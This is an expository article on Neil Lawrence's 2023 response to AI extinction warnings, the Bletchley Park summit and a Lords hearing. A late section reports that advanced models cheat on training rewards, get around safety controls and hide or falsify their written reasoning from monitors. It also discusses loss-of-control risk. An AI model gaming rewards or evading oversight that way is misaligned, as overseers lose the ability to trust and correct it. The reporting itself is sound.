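# Neil Lawrence's response to the 2023 AI extinction warnings and the Bletchley Park summit

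## The 2023 warnings, the summit and Lawrence's role in British AI policy

Neil Lawrence holds the DeepMind chair of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, and for most of 2023 he also chaired the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body. In a letter to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology that June, Lawrence (2023) objected to the direction of public debate about artificial intelligence and warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". He asked the government to continue with measures it had already proposed, above all strengthening existing regulators.

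An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Two public warnings in the spring of 2023 brought the idea from specialist circles into the news, and in November the British government hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems.

### The pause letter and the AI White Paper

The first warning came in March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the effects of new technologies. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest language model, earlier that month. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium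 if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit how developers applied them.

Their main reason was that developers were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They feared a flood of propaganda, the automation of fulfilling work, and nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. They also objected to who was deciding whether to take these risks, a choice they said "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

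The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The Future of Life Institute based its case for a pause partly on present harms, and its newsletter listed bias, disinformation and damage to labour markets among them. The organisers explained in the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

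The letter is dated 22 March but made the news a week later, on the day the British government published its plan for AI, the AI White Paper. DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) covered both. In the White Paper, ministers promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation" and proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, each within its own sector, with some central coordination. Lawrence supported this approach. He summarised the priority as empowering those regulators while the government watched for new problems.

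The pause letter's signatories wanted, at a minimum, new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, public tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm. The White Paper instead relied on existing regulators, assuming that AI would mostly cause problems in areas they already covered. That assumption is reasonable for a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical device. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model whose abilities its own developers cannot predict, because no sector regulator oversees the training of such models.

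### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text. Its signatories said in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it at launch, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

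Who signed the statement mattered more than how many people did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. No leader from Meta had signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis ran companies that built the systems in question, which made the warning hard to dismiss as ignorance but also gave critics reason to question their motives.

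The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the worst outcomes, and that a short text would "open up discussion" and let experts see how many others shared the worry. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted institutions and safeguards in place before the danger arrived, and pointed out that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19.

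British academics responded immediately, and the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* includes ten of their replies. Lawrence's is not among them, but several of the ten made a complaint similar to the one he made a week later. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield saw no evidence of an existential threat and thought the search for one drew attention away from inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing and job interviews. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, suspected the technology companies of a "distraction technique" that shifted responsibility from the people who build AI to the AI itself. Nello Cristianini of Bath objected instead that the signatories had not explained how AI could kill eight billion people, and thought it was up to them to do so.

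Others in the same collection took the danger seriously. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College compared advanced AI to a large number of superintelligent aliens with access to the internet. He argued that it was prudent to treat them as a threat unless someone could prove they would be unable to wipe out humanity. But he also advised readers to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading" when an industry asks to be regulated. Tony Cohn of Leeds thought human-level general AI was not imminent, but he wanted planning for much more powerful systems to begin immediately because international agreements take time.

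Hendrycks answered the charge of distraction by arguing in BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", because work on today's problems could help with later ones. The press release also called for action on harms that people were already suffering, which refutes the accusation that the organisers wanted those harms ignored. The call for action is a weaker answer to the claim that ministers and journalists have limited attention and would give it to the more frightening subject, because that claim is about the statement's effects, whatever its organisers intended.

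### From the White Paper to Bletchley Park

In March, the British government's main statement on AI was a plan for sector regulators and light legislation. In June, only three months later, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, agreed with President Biden that Britain would host an international summit on the risks and regulation of AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The government also set up the £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

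Ministers kept that plan. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* presents the summit as following on from the White Paper consultation, and officials promised a formal response to the consultation by the end of the year. But the focus of the Prime Minister's time and the public announcements changed. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, worried that the global agenda would detract from domestic problems such as bias and misinformation. He wanted the government to publish an analysis of the gaps in existing regulation. In the same article, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, recalled that the first proposal for the summit had been "very much about existential risk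 and biosecurity". The agenda widened over the summer to include misinformation, though Birtwhistle still thought it dealt largely with models that did not yet exist.

The summit was organised around the term "frontier AI". *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, defined it as general-purpose models that can handle many different kinds of work and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The threshold therefore rises as the technology improves. In late 2023 the definition covered the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It excluded powerful single-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as well as the simpler tools that already sorted job applicants or benefit claims. *Frontier AI* acknowledged that some experts thought the risks were overstated, and explained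 that it concentrated on the evidence for risk.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI* makes a case for drawing the line there. When a bridge collapses, engineers can find the mistake in the design. A frontier model is produced by a learning algorithm from enormous quantities of data, and it consists of billions of numbers that its makers cannot read. Developers can still make the model more powerful by spending more on computing, so its capabilities can grow faster than their understanding of it. An article in PoliticsHome added a diplomatic reason, which was that the dangers would cross borders and governments had no shared view of the risks or of what to do about them.

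The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) gives the attendance as about 150 people. Participants included the governments of the United States, China, India and France, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed attendees, lists both organisations behind the spring warnings.

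More than 100 civil society organisations had already signed an open letter to Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity" dominated by narrow interests. The attendance list supports the complaint that workers were left out more strongly than the complaint that only technology companies were invited. It has 46 entries under academia and civil society, slightly more than the number of companies and industry bodies. The 46 include critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but many are universities and research institutes. The Trades Union Congress, which had helped to coordinate the open letter, is not on the list.

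On the first day the governments agreed a joint text, which the British government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It lists 28 countries and the European Union; New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments recognised that deliberate misuse or loss of control of the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the word "extinction". The governments also affirmed that fairness, bias, privacy and accountability needed attention in systems already used in housing, employment and health.

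The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop domestic policies in light of those risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. They set no limit on training and no penalty for companies that ignored them, and they accepted that national approaches would differ, so Britain could sign without changing the White Paper. The government gave some ground on the narrower definition in its discussion paper, since the Declaration's definition of frontier AI also covers specialised systems that could cause harm.

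Ministers told the UK Parliament about two further, more concrete results. They had launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and carry out research, and Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science. Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management at Oxford, thought that the alternative to this summit had been no summit, and that the government therefore deserved credit.

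### Lawrence's posts and interests

Lawrence had worked in the AI industry and advised the government before the 2023 debate. He had been director of machine learning at Amazon in Cambridge for three years when the University of Cambridge appointed him in September 2019 (Goddard, 2019). Before Amazon, he had worked at Microsoft Research and the universities of Manchester and Sheffield. While still at Amazon, he joined the AI Council, a panel of outside experts advising the government. IT Pro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* names Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, as a fellow member. Suleyman later signed the extinction statement.

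From 2021 Lawrence also sat on the advisory board of the CDEI, whose staff developed standards and guidance for the responsible use of data and AI, including the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. In January 2023 the departing chair, Edwina Dunn, announced in *Edwina Dunn reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (2023) that Lawrence would lead the board on an interim basis until September. The board closed on 9 September, almost two months before the summit. Although Lawrence disagreed with the extinction warnings, he described machine learning in his parting remarks, published in the CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), as bringing social change "at a scale and speed for which there is no prior precedent". He thought the problem was as much social as technical and needed people from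 academia, industry, government and charities to work on it together.

The board's register of interests, which the CDEI last updated in November 2022, lists Lawrence's outside roles as independent adviser to the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and director of Epokay Ltd, his own consulting firm. It also lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as a board member.

Lawrence's professorship links him more directly to the argument, because DeepMind funded it. The company gave Cambridge nearly £4 million, of which £3.5 million went to the chair, according to figures that Synced (2019) took from the news site NS Tech. The university promised the holder "full academic freedom" in research. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, publicly welcomed Lawrence's appointment in 2019 and signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Lawrence's letter to the Secretary of State followed seven days later,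 signed with the DeepMind title among his others.

There is no known record that Lawrence signed the pause letter or the extinction statement, commented on either by name, or attended the Bletchley summit. He is connected to the AI Fringe, a series of public events that ran alongside the summit, through ai@cam, the Cambridge AI programme he leads. ai@cam helped bring researchers and members of the public together for 15-minute conversations, first on two double-decker buses in Cambridge and then in London on 1 November, as it had announced beforehand. The London visitors included the People's Panel on AI, twelve people chosen at random from across the UK to draw up recommendations on AI. In its account of the project, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public quotes Lawrence on how explaining research to an outsider can change a scientist's questions, but does not say that he attended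 the event.

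## The June 2023 letter to the Secretary of State

Lawrence wrote to Chloe Smith, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. The Herald reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic the week before the statement, and that the agenda ranged from disinformation to "existential threats".

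In the letter, Lawrence accepted that any new technology brings dangers, but disliked "the steer which the wider public debate has now taken". He wanted the government to stay focused on using technology to serve citizens better. Where people had identified risks, he thought ministers should be discussing practical remedies already under way: a bill on online safety, a bill on competition in digital markets, data intermediaries, and the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. He repeated his support for the AI White Paper, welcomed debate about improving it, and closed with his warning about simplistic narratives.

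This is a claim about priorities. Lawrence gave no reason to think extinction improbable and did not discuss how capable AI systems might become. He may have meant that the danger was unreal, or only that descriptions of it were too crude to guide policy. The second reading fits the letter better, since most of it concerns policy. His research group's web page *AI Council* summarises the letter as "highlighting ongoing measures dealing with the challenges of AI", although it lists the letter under a title about simplistic narratives.

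### The four measures and what became of them

The Online Safety Bill covered illegal material on social media and search engines, and material harmful to children. It became law on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Online Safety Act*, platforms must reduce the risk that people use them for illegal activity and take down illegal content when it appears. Those duties took effect in March 2025, and the duties to protect children followed in July. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block the service. In an implementation plan that it was still updating in July 2026, Ofcom (2023) reported investigations into nearly 100 services. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom found no significant change in the nine months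 after the children's duties began and called this "concerning".

The Act also did not cover all chatbots, though the 2023 debate had started with them. Parliament wrote it for services on which people share content or search the web, and a chatbot may do neither. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. By then there had been reports of chatbots encouraging people to kill themselves. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers acknowledged the gap and proposed a power to place duties about illegal content on the AI services that the Act had missed. The bill they were amending became law on 29 April 2026, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK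 duties* (2026) reported that the final text provided for bringing chatbots under the rules on illegal content. The government had done what Lawrence asked, which was to monitor for new problems and deal with them through existing regulators, but it did so nearly three years after his letter and only after reports of serious harm.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which became an Act in 2024, addresses the market power of the largest technology firms. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then impose binding rules on its conduct there. The regime came into force in January 2025, and that October the CMA designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, according to its *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026). It also designated Google in general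 search. The CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* records three conduct requirements on Google in June 2026 and a proposed decision in October on whether to designate Microsoft for its business software. One of the Google requirements protects publishers whose work appears in AI-generated answers, and the others cover fair ranking and the transfer of users' data, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*. The CMA has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic.

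Data intermediaries are bodies that manage many people's data rights on their behalf. Companies hold large amounts of personal data, and a single customer has little power to bargain with them. A data trust is a kind of intermediary that pools its members' data or rights and has a fiduciary responsibility to act in their interests. The UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) gives the example of Worker Info Exchange, which requests data on behalf of gig-economy workers so they can challenge automated decisions.

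This measure has progressed least. British data protection law explicitly allows people to delegate some rights, such as the right to complain to the regulator. It does not explicitly allow them to delegate the right to obtain their data or move it elsewhere, and companies cite that ambiguity when they turn intermediaries away. Few people know intermediaries exist. The government opened its consultation on these problems on 8 June 2026, three years and two days after Lawrence's letter, and still described the sector as "nascent".

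The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is for the government's own use of algorithms. Under it, public bodies record how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions, and the government publishes these records online. In 2020 an algorithm estimated grades for pupils who could not sit their exams because of COVID-19, and it unfairly favoured private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that secrecy made this and similar failures worse.

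The standard dates from November 2021, but public bodies had published only six records by spring 2024, judging by the figures in Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Ministers then made it compulsory for central government, as they had announced in their February 2024 response to the AI White Paper consultation. The total reached 59 in May 2025 and 125 by April 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments, not including their associated public bodies, had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. Departments can still use a bad tool after publishing a record of it, although the record helps outsiders find and question the tool.

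There is little evidence that the summit and talk of extinction displaced the programme of ordinary regulation Lawrence wanted. Three of the four measures went ahead during or soon after the period when the summit dominated the government's announcements on AI. The fourth stalled because of unclear law, reluctant companies and low public awareness, according to respondents to the government's call for evidence. Ministers might still have moved faster without the summit.

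### Which of the signatories' concerns the measures reach

In June 2023, the month of Lawrence's letter, three researchers at the Center for AI Safety described the dangers behind the extinction statement in more detail. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides them into malicious use, a competitive race between developers, accidents caused by organisational failings, and "rogue" AIs that people cannot control.

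Lawrence's four measures overlap with part of that list. The Online Safety Act applies to illegal material that someone makes with AI and posts on a platform. Competition law and data intermediaries could reduce the power of large companies over markets and personal data. The pause letter's signatories had also objected to leaving decisions to technology executives. But the CMA's task is to promote competition, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw rivalry between developers as a danger in itself, because a company that fears losing will be tempted to release a system before it is safe. Breaking a dominant firm's hold on a market would not slow this race and could bring more companies into it.

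None of the four deals with losing control of a capable system. None requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft or show that it can be shut down. The transparency standard applies to public bodies, so it does not cover a private laboratory's experiments. Lawrence introduced the four as examples, and he also wanted the government to watch for "emergent issues", which could in principle include loss of control. He did not say who would do this or what access to the companies they would need.

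### British reactions and the case for doing both

Lawrence's letter was milder than some of the comments the Science Media Centre had collected from British academics a week earlier. Noel Sharkey and Mhairi Aitken denied that there was any existential threat, but Lawrence did not. He was closer to Carissa Véliz of Oxford, who worried that the emphasis on extinction distracted from the erosion of democracy, and to Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London. Liakata thought the risk of extinction should be discussed and mitigated, but gave the highest priority to human misuse of AI, including the concentration of knowledge and power in a few companies. Andrew Rogoyski of Surrey thought the threat could be real and might arrive as an economic shock. He was relieved that the government had noticed how far its "laissez faire approach" was out of step with other countries, whereas Lawrence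 was asking ministers to keep that approach.

The statement's organisers rejected the idea that people must choose between addressing present and future risks. Dan Hendrycks repeated this to the Associated Press, in a report by O'Brien, and added that nobody was claiming GPT-4 already posed a danger on that scale. He said the statement was a single sentence so that scientists who disagreed about the likeliest risks and the best remedies could all sign it. This partly explains the simplicity that critics complained about, but avoiding disagreement about remedies also meant the statement was of limited use to a minister choosing between them.

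Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. They said that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and that competition pushes organisations to deploy them without enough checks. To illustrate the reliability problem, they cited a health system that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in for it. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the system discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan feared the same kind of mismatch between instruction and behaviour in far more powerful systems.

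They recommended public oversight of computing power, independent audits of AI laboratories, human control of critical decisions and more money for safety research. None of these is among Lawrence's four measures, although audits would help with his concerns as well as theirs. They conceded that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction. After the summit, Britain's four national academies similarly called for systems to mitigate both the immediate effects of AI and the longer-term concerns about existential risk, in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences).

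### Huw Price's argument about the burden of proof

The philosopher Huw Price had been academic director of two Cambridge research centres, one of them devoted to existential risk. He was responding to a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which had told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and he did not mention Lawrence. He first made the case that July with the historian Matthew Connelly. The later version, Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, can be set out in five steps:

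1. The worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Extinction would be far worse than the disasters that safety rules usually cover. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats that as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species.
3. When a risk is new, there is no record of past failures to consult, so people should listen to experts. Some leading AI researchers, among them Stuart Russell, are worried.
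4. Wrongly dismissing the danger would cost much more than wrongly taking it seriously. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to set it aside, just as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial.
5. *Nature*'s editors did not have the expertise to meet that burden, so their dismissal was "little short of reckless".

Price did not claim that AI would cause a catastrophe. The argument holds even if the worried experts are probably wrong, as long as the chance that they are right is not tiny.

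The aviation figure is the weakest part. It is a frequency per flight, counted over millions of flights, and it is unclear what would correspond to one flight in the development of AI. A more serious problem is that step four considers the harm of ignoring a real danger but gives little weight to the harm of acting on a false one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters "much worse" if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose harms included inequality. This objection is much stronger against a ban or a long moratorium than against testing models or funding research, which would do little harm if the danger proves imaginary.

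Lawrence's letter does better than the *Nature* editorial on Price's test. He did not accuse anyone of fearmongering or question the signatories' motives, and a person can find a narrative simplistic without dismissing the risk it describes. But he was advising a minister about where to direct attention, and he neither proposed anything for loss of control nor estimated how likely it was. If he meant that the government could safely take no action on the danger, he would need a strong argument under Price's principle, and the letter does not contain one.

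### The extinction debate in late 2026

In 2023 Hendrycks was warning about systems that did not yet exist, but by the autumn of 2026 people inside the leading companies were worried about models they had already built. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, that is, to make it reliably act as people intend.

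Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In the same week Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

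*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described the problem in greater detail in November. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. One difficulty is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models become better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety controls. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it.

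After these accounts, it is hard to call the best-informed warnings "simplistic". In 2023 Nello Cristianini could fairly complain that the signatories had not described any path to extinction. Researchers can now explain how control might fail and point to signs of it in their own tests, although they have said less about how a loss of control would lead to everyone's death. The percentages are still personal judgements, and VandeHei and Allen called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Critics also say the companies are exaggerating to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. That is more plausible of an executive with shares to sell than of a researcher who resigns, or of employees who say their company's next product may be too dangerous to release.

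Lawrence's point about priorities does not depend on the warnings being simplistic, and present harms remain. Axios noted that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres well before extinction became a popular subject. But some people in the industry now want companies to keep their most powerful models internal, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The measures in Lawrence's letter concern online services, dominant firms, personal data and the government's own software, so they would give a British regulator almost no say over a model that a company had trained but never released.

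## The September 2023 Lords hearing and the focus on frontier AI

On 12 September 2023, three months after his letter to the Secretary of State, Lawrence gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on the part of British policy that dealt with the most advanced models. The hearing took place seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, and he appeared beside Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce. The transcript is the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

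The hearing opened an inquiry into how large language models would develop over the next three years. The other witnesses were Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, and Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that released open models. Lawrence told the committee that he was speaking independently of Cambridge. By then the government had disbanded both bodies through which he had advised it, the AI Council in July and the CDEI's advisory board three days before the hearing.

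### Hogarth's case for security first

Hogarth thought people underestimated AI because they are bad at imagining exponential growth. Over the previous decade, he said, developers had multiplied the computing power behind a single model by 100 million, and might multiply it again by up to a million in the next. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion. He expected "some pretty breathtaking capabilities" to follow.

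Private companies were doing nearly all of this work, and the government could not check it. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a system card, a document summarising its own safety tests. Hogarth considered that an earnest effort, but he did not want governments to depend on companies "marking their own homework". He contrasted AI with in vitro fertilisation, which Britain had regulated successfully because its universities and public bodies already understood the science. In AI, many leading academics had left for companies. The department had one researcher with a machine-learning background when Hogarth arrived, and eleven weeks later he had a team of ten.

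He prioritized two dangers. A model that writes software well can also help someone attack computer systems, and a model that is good at biology could make a biological attack easier. The Taskforce's advisory board therefore included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, as well as the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser.

Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience. He said the Taskforce would deal with national security first and then turn to the opportunities, and he called the order of work "a sequencing challenge". He also argued that security failures affect ordinary people. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and cost about £90 million.

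### Lawrence's doubts about a central team

Lawrence supported the idea of a team backed by the top of government. He had pressed for something similar while on the AI Council, after finding at Amazon that machine learning spread through a company only when senior executives understood it.

Lawrence was less sure that a central team's knowledge would reach the rest of government. Management researchers call an organisation's ability to take in and use outside ideas its "absorptive capacity". An organisation can place specialists alongside the staff who do the daily work, as Amazon did, so that the specialists understand the problem and the staff feel they own the solution, or it can gather the specialists in one central group. Lawrence said that a central group brings in deep expertise faster but "really struggles to distribute" it. The Taskforce was such a group, so a great deal depended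 on which projects it chose. Lawrence had chaired a panel that suggested projects to the department, including work with the call centres that handle the public's dealings with government.

He accepted that the security risks were real, but wondered why the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. The United States had put a comparable task force under its deputy secretary of defence. There is some tension between this idea and his worry about isolation, because a team inside the ministry would have been closer to people who understood the threats but further from the call centres. He also wanted Britain to work quickly with Canada, which had invested in AI research for years, and with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. He argued that the United States could ignore either Britain or Canada alone, but would find it harder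 to ignore both.

Lawrence also thought the Taskforce was getting too much attention for its size. He described its budget as £100 million over five years, while UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, spent about £7 billion a year. On those figures, the Taskforce would cost about 0.3% of the research budget. He was "utterly confused" that ministers could announce a safety summit and a £30 million hub for responsible AI at the same time, yet hardly anyone discussed the hub or the research Britain was already funding. He attributed this to a new department still getting established.

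Lawrence had advised the government for seven years, and he admitted to being "a little annoyed" at Hogarth's remarks about missing expertise. But Hogarth was describing a shortage of people who could spend months testing a model for dangerous abilities, which members of a part-time advisory board cannot do, even if they can tell ministers what to worry about.

### Scribes, open models and advertising

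Lawrence was more concerned about who would control the technology. He had brought a 3D-printed copy of a clay tablet from the ancient city of Nippur, on which a scribe had listed landowners' corn yields. He compared the tablet to an Excel spreadsheet and the scribes to software engineers, a modern guild with "an incredible amount of power over Governments". Writing was first used by accountants and later by poets, and Lawrence hoped that language models would open up computing in a similar way, to the NHS or to a car-parts manufacturer in Rotherham. He feared that such organisations would be shut out while propagandists got access.

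Lawrence thought the outcome would depend partly on whether models were open or closed. Developers publish open models for others to run and modify, but keep closed models on their own computers and sell access to them. Open-source software had once allowed Google to compete with Microsoft. Now, Lawrence said, the largest firms wanted closed systems because they did not want anyone to disrupt them, and he saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. He acknowledged the security argument for keeping powerful models away from criminals. His criticism extended to Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind had funded his chair.

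The other question was how companies would make money. An ad-funded social media company makes money by holding people's attention. Lawrence argued that even simple algorithms, deployed at the scale of social media, had created echo chambers and spread misinformation in ways their designers could not have predicted. A company that sells subscriptions has more reason to give its users what they want over the long term. He described the four combinations of open or closed models with advertising or subscriptions, and said he had no clear answer about which to choose.

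When Baroness Featherstone asked where the balance of power would lie, Lawrence said that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was telling the United States it had to back its large technology companies. Lawrence feared that leaving those companies in control would amount to "autocracy by the back door". He said a democracy had to look for other solutions even if Schmidt were right. He named the central function that the AI White Paper had proposed for coordinating regulators and monitoring risks, which would improve oversight but not change who owned the models.

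Hogarth had answered the same question a few minutes earlier and shared part of the worry, noting that companies kept the training data of closed models secret, that the leading firm could use its revenue to stay ahead, and that a government might have to hand citizens' data to a foreign supplier. But he did not accept that openness was the solution. He said that companies often open their products for commercial reasons, as Google did with Android to catch up with Apple, and that biologists do not openly carry out research that makes pathogens more dangerous. A company can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one, and criminals had already adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. He added that openness could also speed up development at a time when capabilities were advancing faster than safety.

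The disagreement is partly about which mistake would be easier to undo. Hogarth was right that a published model cannot be withdrawn, while a competition authority can act against a dominant firm later. Lawrence's comparison with scribes is a reason to doubt that the authority would act, because a government that depends on a few companies for technical knowledge is poorly placed to discipline them. The two men's arguments support each other on this point, because a team of public officials who can test models gives ministers advice from outside the companies, which is one protection against regulatory capture.

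### What the summit discussed

Participants at Bletchley Park held eight roundtables on the first day, and the British government published the chairs' summaries. Several of Lawrence's concerns came up. The roundtable on the role of scientists, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, warned against "the concentration of power we have seen with the internet" and recommended discussing open and closed models "not too heatedly". Participants in a session on AI's effects on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, asked governments to make better use of the tools they already had, a request similar to one in Lawrence's June letter. They also wanted tests of AI models to include social effects.

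Other roundtables were closer to Hogarth's position. One concluded that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release. Participants in the session on loss of control, which a government minister chaired, agreed that existing models posed no existential risk but found too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. They thought stronger measures might be suitable in the near term, possibly including a pause in some aspects of frontier development, which was a weaker form of the pause letter's central demand.

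The summaries do not mention regulatory capture, advertising, defence ministries or the problem of spreading expertise from a central team to public services. Each summary is only a few bullet points long, so participants may have raised these subjects without it being recorded. Concentration of power did come up, but the governments made no commitment about it in the Bletchley Declaration.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the Lords inquiry that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". McLean replied that the government's work remained balanced even though its public rhetoric had changed. The committee found some evidence for this in continuing programmes on fairness, university research and business adoption of AI. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, conceded that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk. He denied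 that closing the AI Council and the CDEI board meant the government had lost interest in responsible innovation, and said the government needed more agile advice.

Lawrence's complaint about attention is therefore better supported than any suggestion that ministers had abandoned other work. But the Taskforce's remit did narrow. In April 2023 ministers had asked it to build up British capability and encourage the use of safe models. In November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute and left public-sector use and British capability to the department, so Hogarth's team lost the later items on his list before it could start on them.

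### The committee's conclusions

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, quotes Lawrence's warning about regulatory capture and concludes that the risk is "real and growing". The committee explained that capture can occur without lobbying, when officials who lack technical knowledge come to rely on a small circle of industry experts and then write rules that keep out new competitors. It recommended making market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and having outsiders systematically challenge official advice.

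The committee also wanted more openness about conflicts of interest and used Hogarth as its example. He had invested in AI companies before his appointment, and had told the September hearing that he was selling holdings at some cost to himself. The committee praised his public service and saw no link between his investments and the change in policy, but it thought the government should have published more about the arrangements.

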